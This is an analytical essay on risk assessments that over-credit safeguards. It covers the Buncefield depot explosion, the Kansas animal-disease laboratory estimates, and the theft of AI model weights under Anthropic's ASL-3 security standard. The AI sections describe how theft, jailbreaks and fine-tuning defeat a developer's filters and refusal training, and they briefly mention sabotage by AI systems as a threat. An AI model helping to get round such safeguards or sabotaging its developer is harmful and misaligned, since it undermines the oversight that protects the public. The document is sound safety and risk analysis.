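Early on 11 December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, and the vapour exploded. Both of the tank's level devices had failed, according to *Buncefield*, the official account by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major-hazard sites in England and Wales.

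The gauge showed the control room how full the tank was and was supposed to set off three alarms as the level rose. At 03:05 its reading stopped rising while petrol continued to flow in. The supervisors relied on the alarms to know when to act, but all three depended on that reading, so none sounded.

The second device, an independent high-level switch, was supposed to sound another alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines, but it did neither. Petrol was spilling from the roof vents by 05:37, and a cloud of vapour spread in the still air to about 360 metres across. At 06:01 someone pressed the fire alarm, which started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. The explosion and five-day fire injured more than 40 people but killed nobody.

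The gauge had already stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on 31 August. That is about 50 failures a year, 500 times the rate in the worked example. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and sometimes called the maintenance contractor, Motherwell Control Systems. Nobody established why it stuck. The staff did not record the 14 failures in the site's defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often they happened.

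The switch failed because of a missing padlock. Staff tested the switch by lifting a lever to simulate a full tank. Afterwards they were meant to padlock the lever in a horizontal position, because the switch could not detect a full tank if the lever dropped any lower. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had not explained this, and Motherwell's staff apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering. They installed the switch without it. After each periodic test, the lever was either in the position that disabled the switch or free to fall into it.

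The switch could therefore pass every test and be useless afterwards. Anyone estimating its failure probability from the successful tests would have got a low figure, when the chance of failure in a real overflow was close to 1. The switch also met the conditions for credit on paper, since it could stop an overflow, it had its own sensor and staff tested it regularly. The most important audit question was how its performance could degrade, and nobody at the site knew enough about the lever to answer it.

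Motherwell supplied and installed the switch and also maintained the gauge, so both devices depended on the same firm's competence. The site's managers did little to check that competence, although an independent audit in 2004 had stressed its importance. The COMAH Competent Authority also found that the site depended more on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, and more on the gauge because the switch was often inoperable. Management had not examined the two together. In 2004 the same tank had stayed in use for about three months after staff learned that its previous switch did not work.

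The regulators traced these faults to the way the companies ran the site. Throughput had grown fourfold since the late 1960s, and supervisors on 12-hour shifts sometimes worked 84 hours in seven days. The control screen showed an emergency stop button that nobody had connected. Similarly, AI developers have counted filters that were switched off as safeguards. Auditors checked whether safety systems existed but not whether they worked or whether anyone used them. A contractor wrote the safety report. The operating company had no employees, and its board met twice a year and never scrutinised the report. Prosecutors won convictions against five companies, and the *Buncefield response* from Britain's Health and Safety Executive puts their fines and costs at almost £10 million.

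The site's risk assessments also did not consider more than one tank burning at once, although the operator knew that this could happen. The fire engulfed more than 20 tanks. The explosion was harder to foresee. The Process Safety Leadership Group says that before Buncefield, analysts would have expected an overflow to cause a limited fire that killed perhaps one person on the site. The regulators agree that nobody could reasonably have anticipated such a severe explosion.

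### Do analysts still claim too much?

After the explosion, operators of similar depots used layer of protection analysis to decide how much overfill protection they needed. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, examined 15 of these analyses for the Health and Safety Executive, seven in detail. Many failed to show that their safeguards were independent, and often the same level sensor or controller appeared to be part of more than one safeguard. Analysts usually gave gauges and operators a failure probability of 0.1, taken from the standard without evidence from the site. Several claimed lower probabilities for equipment that did not qualify for them.

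One study counted failure of the gauging system as an initiating event, then took credit for operators responding to the same system's alarms, giving that response a failure probability of 0.3. It also multiplied the estimate by 0.2 for staff training and by 0.5 for the fire alarm and emergency procedures. Chambers and colleagues questioned the first credit and recommended removing the other two. Together, the three credits reduced the estimate for accidents that began with the gauging system by a factor of about 33.

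Analysts also multiply by the chance that the vapour ignites and the chance that someone is nearby, and they overclaimed here too. Some used low staffing levels to justify more than one of these reductions. The Process Safety Leadership Group warns that a site's procedures may send operators towards a suspected leak, so an estimate of the chance that someone is nearby may be correct for an ordinary night but wrong during an overflow.

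These findings are limited because the reviewers worked from documents and did not check the sites. They also thought some of the figures were too cautious. The analysts recommended new or better protection in 11 of the 15 studies, so the excess credit did not usually lead to inaction. They claimed that existing systems were good enough in only three. Only one study included a test of how much its result depended on an uncertain input, so it is hard to tell how many of the conclusions would hold with better data.

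The industry largely accepted the criticism. UKOPA (2008), the association of British pipeline operators, acknowledged that regulators had found fundamental errors in a sample of assessments. The Process Safety Leadership Group then required every credited safeguard to pass all three tests, and it made automatic overfill protection at level 1 the benchmark for large petrol tanks. But it did not require complete separation. Analysts may use a stricter method that gives the control system no credit once it has caused the accident. Because some consider this excessively conservative, the group also allows analysts to claim up to tenfold credit if they can show that the safeguard is sufficiently independent of whatever failed.

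That compromise is reasonable for shared hardware, since engineers can trace which parts two safeguards have in common and calculate the effect. Shared maintenance is harder to see on a diagram. The Buncefield switch was separate from the gauge and had a different design, so an analyst looking only for common parts could have passed it. *Are Your Credits Worthy?* (2012), a talk at an American process-safety congress, asked what happens to a risk assessment that takes credit for good maintenance when the maintenance programme turns out to have numerous deficiencies. The credit should fall as soon as the deficiencies are found. At Buncefield, that would have meant raising the estimated risk of an overflow in the autumn of 2005, when the gauge was sticking but the tank had not yet overflowed.

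## The US animal disease laboratory in Kansas and its two risk estimates

The National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility is a US government laboratory in Manhattan, Kansas, that studies livestock diseases. One of these is foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious viral infection of cattle, pigs and other hoofed animals that the United States has kept out since 1929. The virus can leave a laboratory in the air, in wastewater, on contaminated objects or in a worker's nose. The older laboratory for this research is on Plum Island, off the coast of New York. The new one is on a university campus in cattle country, without the extra protection of the sea.

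Congress withheld construction money until the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had assessed the site's risk and the National Research Council, the arm of the National Academies that advises the government, had reviewed the assessment. DHS produced assessments in 2010 and 2012. The second estimated a yearly risk about a thousand times lower than the first, although the laboratory still existed only as plans.

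### From 70% to 0.11%

The design was only 15% complete when DHS made its first assessment. DHS concluded that the laboratory posed an "extremely low risk" compared with the risk that someone would bring the virus in from abroad. The Council rejected this conclusion in the National Academies' *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Concluding Remarks* because DHS had never estimated the risk from abroad.

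DHS had also not added up its own figures over the laboratory's life. Together they implied a nearly 70% chance that escaped virus would cause an infection outside within 50 years, at a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion. If the risk is the same every year, such escapes would average one about every 42 years. The risk came from virus leaving on contaminated objects or in the airways of workers who wore no respirator.

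The National Academies committee thought the true risk could be even higher. The assessors had ignored the daily washing of animal pens, which throws virus into the air and puts an exceptional load on the air filters. The committee also did not believe their assumption that crews could cull 120 to 720 herds a day in an outbreak.

For the 2012 update, DHS used a design that was 65% complete and considered 142 events that could release the virus. The National Research Council's *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Conclusions* (2012) reports the new estimate as a 0.11% chance of an accidental release over 50 years, or 1 in 46,000 per year.

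The estimated risk from everyday laboratory operations fell even further. In the new assessment, earthquakes and tornadoes were about 20 times more likely than operations to cause a release, so operations contributed only about 1 in a million per year. The 70% figure came entirely from operations, so DHS had cut its estimate of that risk by a factor of more than 20,000.

### What the lower estimate depended on

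| Subject | What DHS planned or assumed in 2012 | The Council's view |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaust air and waste | Fully redundant systems with monitoring | Sound design, but DHS neglected partial failures |
| Building | A zone hardened against winds of up to 228 mph | DHS gave the building too little credit |
| Respirators | Workers always wear them near infected animals | Other laboratories do not require this |
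| Human error | In at least one pathway, several times rarer than in similar facilities | Little justification |
| Virus in laboratory samples | About 36,000 infectious units per millilitre | Too low by a factor of at least 100 |

The Council accepted that the better design might explain some of the fall. It couldn't say how much, because DHS had not systematically varied its assumptions to see how the result changed.

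The respirator rule shows how a change on paper can remove a large risk from an estimate. In the 2010 assessment, workers without respirators contributed about half of the 70%. The National Research Council committee suspected in *Evaluation of Accident Event Modeling* (2012) that DHS had introduced the rule because of this contribution. Researchers at several foot-and-mouth laboratories had considered respirators and decided they were unnecessary. Experiments at Plum Island and at Pirbright, a British laboratory, had found that showering and changing clothes stopped workers from carrying a couple of strains between animal rooms. If that is true of other strains, the 2010 estimate for this route was too high, and DHS lowered it in 2012 for the wrong reason.

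### One pathway worked through

An invented pathway shows how modest errors can produce a very low estimate. Its mask failure rates and hundredfold correction for virus concentration come from the Council's review. The other numbers are made up, so the result does not reproduce DHS's calculation.

Suppose a worker spills a virus sample once a year. The virus infects an animal outside only if the worker's mask fails, the worker then skips the shower on the way out, and the worker carries out a large enough dose.

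DHS assumed that masks would fail 2.5% of the time. According to the National Research Council, DHS took a published failure rate of about 25% for poorly fitting masks and divided it by ten, on the grounds that the laboratory would require masks to fit. Elsewhere the Council puts the failure rate in the study DHS cited, which covered workers in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, at around 75%. The example uses the 25% rate. It also makes skipped showers three times as common and assumes that a hundred times more virus makes infection a hundred times more likely, which is roughly right for small doses.

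| Step | Optimistic figure | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| Spills per year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that the mask fails | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| Chance that the worker skips the shower | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Chance that the virus carried out infects an animal | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Infections per year | 0.000000025 | 0.000075 |
| Average time between infections | 40 million years | 13,000 years |

The corrections multiply to a factor of 3,000, though none is larger than 100. One of the Council's main complaints was that a tenfold error in one input may look minor, but several multiplied together change the result by many orders of magnitude. DHS had described its inputs as conservative, but it sometimes chose the lowest available figure when other data pointed to a higher risk.

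The corrected column still assumes that mask failures and skipped showers are independent. But masks may fail mostly when workers are tired or badly trained, and those workers are also more likely to skip the shower. If the chance of a skipped shower after a mask failure is 0.3, the infection would occur about once in 1,300 years, 30,000 times as often as in the optimistic column.

### Human error and failures that come together

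The 2012 assessors treated all events as independent. The National Research Council said this probably made the estimate too low and could also misrank the contributors to the risk. Greg Baecher, who chaired the Council's committee, compared the problem to the tsunami at Fukushima. He told reporters that ignoring causes shared by several events could understate the risk "possibly by many factors of ten", according to KCUR, a public radio station in Kansas City.

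The rate of human error can also depend on the accident. In KCUR's *NBAF's Real Risk Still Anyone's Guess*, Baecher pointed out that laboratory technicians will make more mistakes during an earthquake, which the assessors had not considered. An error rate measured on ordinary days is therefore too low for the scenarios that dominated the 2012 estimate.

The Council also objected to the ordinary rates. They did not seem to come from published research or experience, and the assessors had left out some of the ways human error could lead to a release. The committee wanted DHS to look for data from similar laboratories. Klotz (2019), in *Supplementary material for "Human error in high-biocontainment labs"*, describes such data as scarce, so analysts often have to borrow error rates from transport, chemical plants and nuclear power. Scarce data are a reason to report a wide range, but they don't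 justify assuming that workers in Kansas will be unusually careful.

Even automatic safeguards depend on people. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific describes its model of laboratory accidents in *Supplemental Information* (2024), which draws on 13 years of records from an Australian animal laboratory. Staff there replaced about 1.5% of air filters each year for reasons other than blockage. An alarm should warn workers when a filter fails, but Gryphon used a human error rate as the alarm's failure rate because it expected workers to silence or ignore alarms far more often than alarms break.

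The Council also criticized DHS for treating equipment as either working perfectly or not working at all. For example, a wastewater system that kills most but not all of the virus may not trigger any sensor. This criticism may be overstated for filters, because Gryphon Scientific reports that the 2012 assessment gave separate probabilities for degraded and failed filters. It is more convincing for the laboratory as a whole, where partial faults in several systems could occur at the same time.

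To account for uncertainty, DHS's assessors ran their model with low, middle and high inputs, then gave the middle result 90% of the weight and the other two 5% each. The National Research Council called this ad hoc and inconsistent with the mathematics of probability. It wanted DHS to sample from the whole range of each input instead.

### The defence

The Department of Homeland Security replied that the low estimate reflected improvements in the design, operating plans and emergency response since 2010. It also pointed out that the Council had found the design sound and the 2012 methods much better than the earlier ones. The department said it would address the remaining questions about its assumptions in later assessments.

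The reply is strongest on the building's design. The Council said that faults in the assessment did not imply faults in the design. It thought DHS had overestimated the risk from earthquakes and tornadoes. DHS had used the wrong type of ground shaking for a low building, which made a dangerous earthquake seem perhaps 20 times more likely than it was, and it had not fully accounted for the structure's strength.

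DHS had less reason to claim credit for its operating plans. In the 2012 assessment, it put off critical parts of the planning until construction began or the laboratory was closer to opening. A background chapter from the National Academies warns that the model may therefore have omitted some risks. DHS also assumed that better surveillance and emergency response would be in place by the planned opening in 2020, but the Council found many of these capabilities limited or missing. It said that if they were not ready in time, the risks and the damage from an outbreak would probably be substantially greater than DHS had estimated.

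DHS was also not a neutral judge. It said the update met a requirement from Congress to demonstrate "how calculated risks have been significantly reduced" by mitigation measures, so it knew in advance that the risk estimate was supposed to fall.

Ron Trewyn, vice president for research at Kansas State University, told KCUR that if DHS had overstated the danger from earthquakes and tornadoes, the true risk was probably below 0.11% and the dispute was "quibbling over small numbers". But without those disasters, almost all of the remaining estimate is the 1 in a million per year for everyday work, which depends on error rates that the Council had found unsupported. Baecher said that the committee did not know how the opposing errors balanced out, and that none of the numbers was reliable enough for judging the risk.

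The Council did not say whether the government should build the laboratory, because that depends on how much risk is acceptable. The government built the laboratory and held an opening ceremony in 2023.

### Theft, sabotage and other work outside the estimate

Both risk estimates cover only accidents and exclude terrorist acts and malicious threats, according to the National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012). The Council describes this as a limit on scope and does not report any argument that attacks were too rare to matter or that security would stop them. The exclusion is odd because, according to a chapter from the National Academies, Congress had ordered an assessment of "biosafety and biosecurity", and biosecurity usually includes protection against theft and misuse.

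The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had considered such threats elsewhere. Its 2008 *NBAF Draft Environmental Impact Statement* covers intentional acts by terrorists, criminals, employees and others. DHS also prepared a threat assessment that estimated the security risks at the six candidate sites, according to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the NBAF Site-Specific Risk Assessment*.

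Analyzing attacks separately can be reasonable, since they are hard to express as a yearly frequency and a detailed account of weaknesses could help an attacker. But the 0.11% then covers only the risk of an accident. An employee who steals a vial doesn't have to get past the air filters or the wastewater treatment, so the credit given to those safeguards has almost no bearing on the risk of theft.

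DHS made another large exclusion when it assessed the part of the building that handles the most dangerous viruses, such as Nipah, which can kill people. It considered only the risks particular to working with large animals. The Council objected that this treated all other work in those rooms as free of risk.

### The Boston laboratory

Boston University's National Emerging Infectious Diseases Laboratory went through a similar dispute. Massachusetts approved its environmental report in 2004, but a state court overturned the approval in July 2006. In a separate federal lawsuit, the court's comments led the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to draft another risk assessment. The National Research Council reviewed the draft in November 2007 and faulted its choice of worst cases.

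The Kansas assessors discounted serious events almost to nothing. An assessor can also exclude the worst events altogether by choosing worst cases that are too mild. NIH then prepared additional assessments and asked the National Research Council to advise on them. The committee was still doing so in December 2011, when it sent NIH the letter published as *Continuing Assistance to the National Institutes of Health* (2011).

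### What recorded escapes suggest

In 1978 foot-and-mouth virus spread from the Plum Island laboratory to animals in outdoor pens, though it did not leave the island. In 2007 it escaped from the Pirbright site in southern England and infected cattle on nearby farms. The Council noted that few facilities resemble the one in Kansas, so records of past escapes can't validate either estimate precisely, but they can show whether an estimate is plausible.

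Suppose that 50 laboratories had each worked with the virus for 50 years, for a total of 2,500 laboratory-years, which is probably an overestimate. At the 2012 rate of 1 in 46,000 per year, the chance of at least one release would be about 5%. At the rate for everyday work alone, it would be about 1 in 400. Either these laboratories were much less safe than DHS expected the new one to be, or DHS's estimate was too low.

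The 2010 estimate also fits the records badly. At its rate of one escape in 42 years, the same laboratories would have caused about 60 outbreaks, more than the records support even if some escapes went unnoticed. The true risk for a typical laboratory of this kind probably lies between the two estimates.

Pirbright was an old site, and a modern building should do much better at first. But the 2012 estimate covers 50 years, and the Council warned that it would hold only if the government kept paying for maintenance and trained staff.

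British investigators concluded in 2007 that the virus that escaped from Pirbright had probably leaked from the site's drains. Yet the National Research Council found that the assessors had left leaks outside the containment area and power supply failures out of their 2012 event trees.

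## Stolen model weights and the attackers a security standard leaves out

Both Kansas estimates left out theft. An AI developer has more reason to include it, because a thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training, can run the model with enough computing power.

Most of a developer's safeguards run on its own servers and have no effect on a stolen copy of the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, screens requests and answers with classifiers, vets customers who need unfiltered access, and pays hackers to report jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer requests its safeguards should block). The model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests is part of the weights, but a thief can probably remove it with some further training. Anthropic also kept some material out of the training data to make its models less dangerous, but the February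 edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that a sophisticated thief could plausibly undo this too.

Theft is therefore a common-cause failure, because it defeats every filter at once. Suppose a developer has three independent filters, and an attacker has a 1 in 10 chance of getting past each and so a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past all three. If the attacker also has a 1 in 100 chance of stealing the weights, the total chance of success is about 11 in 1,000, and theft accounts for over 90% of it.

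A company also cannot recall model weights once someone has stolen them. When Anthropic left its bioweapon filters off for one group of users for eleven months, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports, it could still switch them back on.

### Planning against a stated attacker

No guard force can defeat every conceivable attacker, so nuclear regulators tell plants which attackers to plan for. They call the description of these attackers the design basis threat. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) version for power plants includes well-trained attackers who are willing to die, a helper on the inside, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The exact number of attackers and their weapons are secret. At least every three years, the NRC stages a mock attack at each plant to see whether the guards can stop it.

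The NRC also leaves out some attackers. Under a rule from 1967, a plant doesn't need special defences against enemies of the United States, including foreign governments. In 2007 the NRC decided that plants' guards didn't have to be able to stop an attack from the air, and relied on the military and other federal agencies to do that.

A standard like this makes the plant responsible for the attackers it lists and the government responsible for the rest. A plant that passes every mock attack has shown nothing about the risk from stronger attackers. An AI developer that borrows the method has to say who will deal with the attackers its standard leaves out.

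### An attacker who chooses the weak point

For years the US Department of Homeland Security often calculated terrorism risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence. The three factors correspond roughly to threat frequency, conditional failure probability and harm.

In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued in *Risk Analysis* that the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence ignores correlations between its three factors. Intelligent attackers look for weak points, so the threat to one target depends on how well the defender has protected it and the others. Cox wanted analysts to model how attackers adapt as they pursue their goals, instead of giving each attack a fixed probability.

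Suppose a developer keeps its weights at two data centres. Thieves make one attempt a year, past attempts have split evenly between the sites, and an attempt at either site succeeds 20% of the time. The developer can afford to make one site ten times more secure or both sites twice as secure. A successful theft does the same harm in every case, so the table omits harm.

| Security | Thefts per year according to the formula | Thefts per year if thieves choose the weaker site |
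|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| One site ten times more secure | 0.11 | 0.2 |
| Both sites twice as secure | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The formula makes the two improvements look almost equally good. But if thieves can tell which site is weaker, the first improvement achieves nothing, because every attempt goes to the site the developer did not improve. If thieves have only a vague idea of which site is weaker, the true figure is between 0.11 and 0.2.

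The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) reached a similar conclusion. It accepted the formula for natural hazards, since a building's weakness doesn't make a storm more likely to hit it, but found the formula inadequate for terrorism. It told the department to treat risk as some function of the three factors and to study methods such as game theory and red teams.

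An attacker who wants a Claude model's abilities can use it through a customer account, train another model on its answers (known as distillation), or steal the weights. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of Anthropic's second risk report, says the company expects theft to become more attractive as it checks customers more strictly and makes distillation harder. A developer that takes credit for better filters should therefore also raise its estimate of the threat to its weights.

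### The break-in at Y-12

A site that prepares for strong attackers can still fail against weak ones. Early on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee. They reached the building that holds the country's main store of weapons-grade uranium, painted slogans on it and hammered on its wall. They were far less capable than the attackers the guards had trained to fight.

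The Department of Energy's inspector general found that security cameras were broken and repairs were slow. False alarms were so common that guards had little reason to take a real one seriously. Guards inside the building heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance work.

The plant's test results had not always been reliable either. The guards did well in a mock attack in 2003, but the inspector general later found that some of them had seen computer simulations of the attack beforehand. An assessor who relied on that test would have given the guards too much credit, even against attackers the standard covered. A list of covered attackers therefore needs evidence, ideally from unannounced attempts to break in.

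### What Anthropic's standard covers

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections that it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. It had not established that the model needed them, but it could no longer rule this out. ASL-3 includes a standard for securing the model's weights.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, defines the standard's scope. The standard covers criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, most employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It leaves out state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with similar resources, and insiders who can get access to systems that process the weights.

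In that version, Anthropic justified leaving out the states and the ten groups by saying that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This argument is about the model's capabilities, and if it is right, a theft by these attackers would not matter much, however easy it was.

By February 2026 the company was giving a different reason. In the risk report, Anthropic says that theft would be difficult for most attackers, "excluding sophisticated insiders and attackers with nation-state backing", and that defending against those two groups "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The list of excluded attackers had hardly changed, but the two reasons have opposite implications for a risk estimate. An assessor can justify a low figure if an attacker would gain nothing from the model, but has to assume that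 an attempt would probably succeed if the company can't stop the attacker.

The February report describes ten security controls, one of which limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems. If the weights take up two terabytes, a thief with a connection of one gigabit per second could copy them in about four and a half hours. At a hundredth of that speed, it would take more than 18 days. The delay helps only if somebody notices the transfer. Another control requires a second employee to approve access to the weights, so a thief needs an accomplice or has to deceive a colleague.

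Readers can't tell how well these controls work. The August report also lists ten controls, and ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic withheld caveats about six of them without saying which. Withholding them is reasonable because they could help a thief, but it means outsiders have to rely on auditors who have seen the full text, as they do for the secret details of a nuclear plant's design basis threat.

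### Theft by the attacker, and theft followed by spread

One chapter of the February report covers the risk from known chemical and biological weapons in the hands of individuals or small groups with limited resources. Anthropic rates this risk as very low but not negligible. It considers eight ways such people might get lasting help from a model, and keeps one of them secret. It is most concerned about jailbreaks that anyone can find online.

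In threat variant 5, the would-be attacker steals the weights. Anthropic answers that theft would be very challenging for the majority of attackers. This is a fair use of the security standard, because the standard covers most of the attackers in this scenario. Taking credit for the standard here isn't circular, but the credit is justified only as far as the evidence shows that the controls work.

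In threat variant 6, someone else steals the weights and distributes a version without safeguards, which the would-be attacker then uses. Anthropic calls this unlikely because theft is difficult and the thief would have to make the model widely available without the company noticing and shutting it down.

The first of these reasons is weaker than it was for variant 5, because the thief no longer has to be a small group with limited resources. It could be a state agency that wants the model for its own purposes and later leaks it, sells it or loses it to another hacker. The capability argument doesn't cover this case either, because even if a state that can already make biological weapons would gain little from Claude, a small group that gets the state's copy could gain a lot.

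The second reason depends on how the model spreads. A model of several terabytes needs expensive hardware, so few people could run it at home, and a company that offered it to the public would be easy to find. A criminal group that shared it privately would be much harder to detect. To estimate this risk, an assessor needs the chance that any attacker, including those the standard leaves out, steals the weights, and the chance that the stolen copy then spreads. Anthropic gives no figure for either in the public version.

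### The change on insiders in 2025

Anthropic narrowed its standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic (2026) describes the change on its policy page as a minor revision to a footnote.

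The change is larger than it sounds because of how "sophisticated insider" is defined. The term includes anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. The standard leaves out these employees, who could steal the weights most easily, but still covers employees without such access.

The changelog gives Anthropic's reasons. In the company's main weapons scenario, many people gain access to an unguarded model. Anthropic thinks a universal jailbreak (one that works across a wide range of dangerous questions) is more likely to cause this than theft. It also says few employees could steal the weights. For models that can automate AI research, it expects the main danger to be sabotage by the AI systems themselves.

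The first reason does not account for a single insider publishing the weights, which would give large numbers of people access to an unguarded model. The number of capable employees is also of little use without an estimate of how likely each one is to steal the weights. If 100 people had access and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of copying them, the chance of theft would be about 1% per year, the same as in the example with three filters, where theft made up over nine tenths of the risk.

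Although the standard excludes insiders, they still need a colleague's approval to reach the weights, and Anthropic monitors its systems for suspicious behaviour. But the company no longer has to show that these controls would stop insiders from stealing the weights, so an assessor can't cite compliance with the standard as evidence that they would.

### Novel weapons and the capability argument

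The February report deals separately with new chemical and biological weapons that could do more damage than COVID-19. For these, Anthropic focuses on moderately well-resourced programmes and cites evidence that some countries run secret ones. Attackers of this kind may have state backing that the ASL-3 standard does not cover.

Anthropic nevertheless rates the risk as low, with substantial uncertainty. It bases this rating on the limited abilities of Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, and takes no credit for security. This avoids circular credit, because a model that can't help a weapons programme is no more useful to that programme after a theft.

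The evidence for limited capability was mixed. In one trial, experts with doctorates made 5.6 critical errors on average when they tried to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Anthropic treats 1.8 or more as a sign that the model falls short of the dangerous level. But on a test of creative biology, the model scored 0.603, against 0.14 for people with doctorates. Anthropic also said it had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of help would matter most to such a programme.

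The capability argument will no longer hold if a later model is good enough to help build a novel weapon. Suppose weapons programmes try to steal a developer's weights once every ten years and succeed half the time. While the model is of no use to them, these thefts add nothing to the risk of a novel weapon. Once a new model crosses the threshold, there will be a useful theft about every 20 years, even though neither the attackers nor the security has changed. The programme would still have to build the weapon, but the developer could no longer rely on either of its two reasons for a low rating.

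Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) sets out what the company would do at that point. It recommends that the whole industry adopt security strong enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model, and to advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to the most worrying threats. The company could do more, but the plan doesn't require it to extend the security standard to the attackers that ASL-3 leaves out.

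The wording of the threshold also determines when the argument stops applying. Until May 2026, a model crossed it if it could significantly help a team of experts create such weapons. Anthropic now asks whether the model can substitute for one of the few hundred specialists whose skills are the main obstacle, which it says better reflects the threat. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls this a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that path. A model might speed up every other part of a programme without crossing the new threshold. In August, Anthropic still rated the risk as low with substantial uncertainty.

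### RAND's five security levels

In 2024, RAND, a US research organisation, published a scale by Sella Nevo and colleagues for the security of model weights. The scale defines each level by the strongest attackers that a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers that the developer can probably stop | Rough size of their operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
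| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in ordinary operations | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The ASL-3 standard covers most of the attackers at level 3, such as criminal gangs and corporate spies, but leaves out the insiders with the best access. This comparison is only about the attackers named in each standard, not how well Anthropic's controls work.

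Anthropic recommends about level 4 for the industry once models can do the work of scarce weapons specialists. It recommends roughly the same level for models that can automate AI research, but wants those models protected even against teams backed by the strongest states. Level 4 would not stop one of those states if it made the theft a top priority. Anthropic partly resolves this mismatch by counting only attackers who are not bound by a credible international or industry safety regime. If no such regime exists, the strongest states count as attackers and level 4 is too low.

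Other developers' targets are no stricter for biological weapons. In the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommended about RAND's level 2 for models that could give significant help with weapons of mass destruction, and reserved level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI didn't use RAND's levels in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. It listed the kinds of controls that a highly capable model needs, and said it would halt development of models at its "critical" level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI didn't name the attackers it has in mind, so outsiders have trouble telling which thefts it means to prevent.

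### Leaks and insider cases

As of December 2026, there appears to have been no publicly confirmed theft of the weights of a leading developer's best closed model, but there have been smaller cases. In 2023 someone leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA about a week after the company began sharing them with approved researchers. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies remained easy to find, which gives little reason to think a developer could shut down a stolen model once it had spread. In 2024 the French company Mistral said that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model.

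Two other cases involved secrets but not weights. US prosecutors charged a Google engineer in 2024 with copying more than 500 confidential files, mostly about its AI computing systems, over about a year. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology. OpenAI did not announce the breach, which *The New York Times* revealed more than a year later.

In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key to its models. According to ai.rud.is, they could use the unreleased Mythos Preview model for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out. They didn't get any weights, but if they had, cutting off their access would not have stopped them from using the copies.

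Other companies can also imitate a model without stealing it. In September 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese labs including Moonshot and DeepSeek of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Such copying usually means distillation, which doesn't require access to the weights.

The lack of a confirmed theft is some evidence against frequent, noisy attacks. It is much weaker evidence against theft by states, because a state that stole a model would have strong reason to use it quietly.

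### The reply that no company can stop a determined state

Anthropic acknowledged in August that it can't defend against the most capable states or sophisticated insiders, and said that no other leading AI developer can either. RAND's researchers expected that reaching level 5 protection would take years of work and help from governments. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused until they were secure, less careful ones would set the pace and the world might end up less safe.

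*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by the AI governance institute GovAI, accepts part of this. It concludes that, on balance, honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. It also raises the concern that other developers will use the new policy as an excuse to weaken their own.

A thief also gains less if a similar model is available for free. One blogger, at ai.rud.is, considers GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, as capable as Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. If this is even roughly right, stealing Mythos 5 would add little to the danger. The argument weakens as the gap between the best closed and open models grows. It also covers only the risk that one developer adds, so the total risk could still be high.

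The reply that no company can stop a determined state is a good defence against a charge of negligence, since a company can't be blamed for failing to do the impossible. It does not support a low risk estimate. If the reply is true, the chance that security fails once such a state attacks is close to 1, and the assessor should use that figure. A low estimate then has to come from evidence that states rarely try to steal weights, that they would gain little, or that the model would not spread further.

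Nuclear plant operators can leave foreign armies out of their plans because a government has accepted responsibility for stopping them. Anthropic has begun research on security against the world's best-resourced attackers and promises to advise policymakers on threats from novel weapons. Neither step makes anyone else responsible for protecting the model weights in the meantime, so the risk of theft by a state still belongs in the developer's risk estimate.

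## Two AI safeguards that were counted while they were not working

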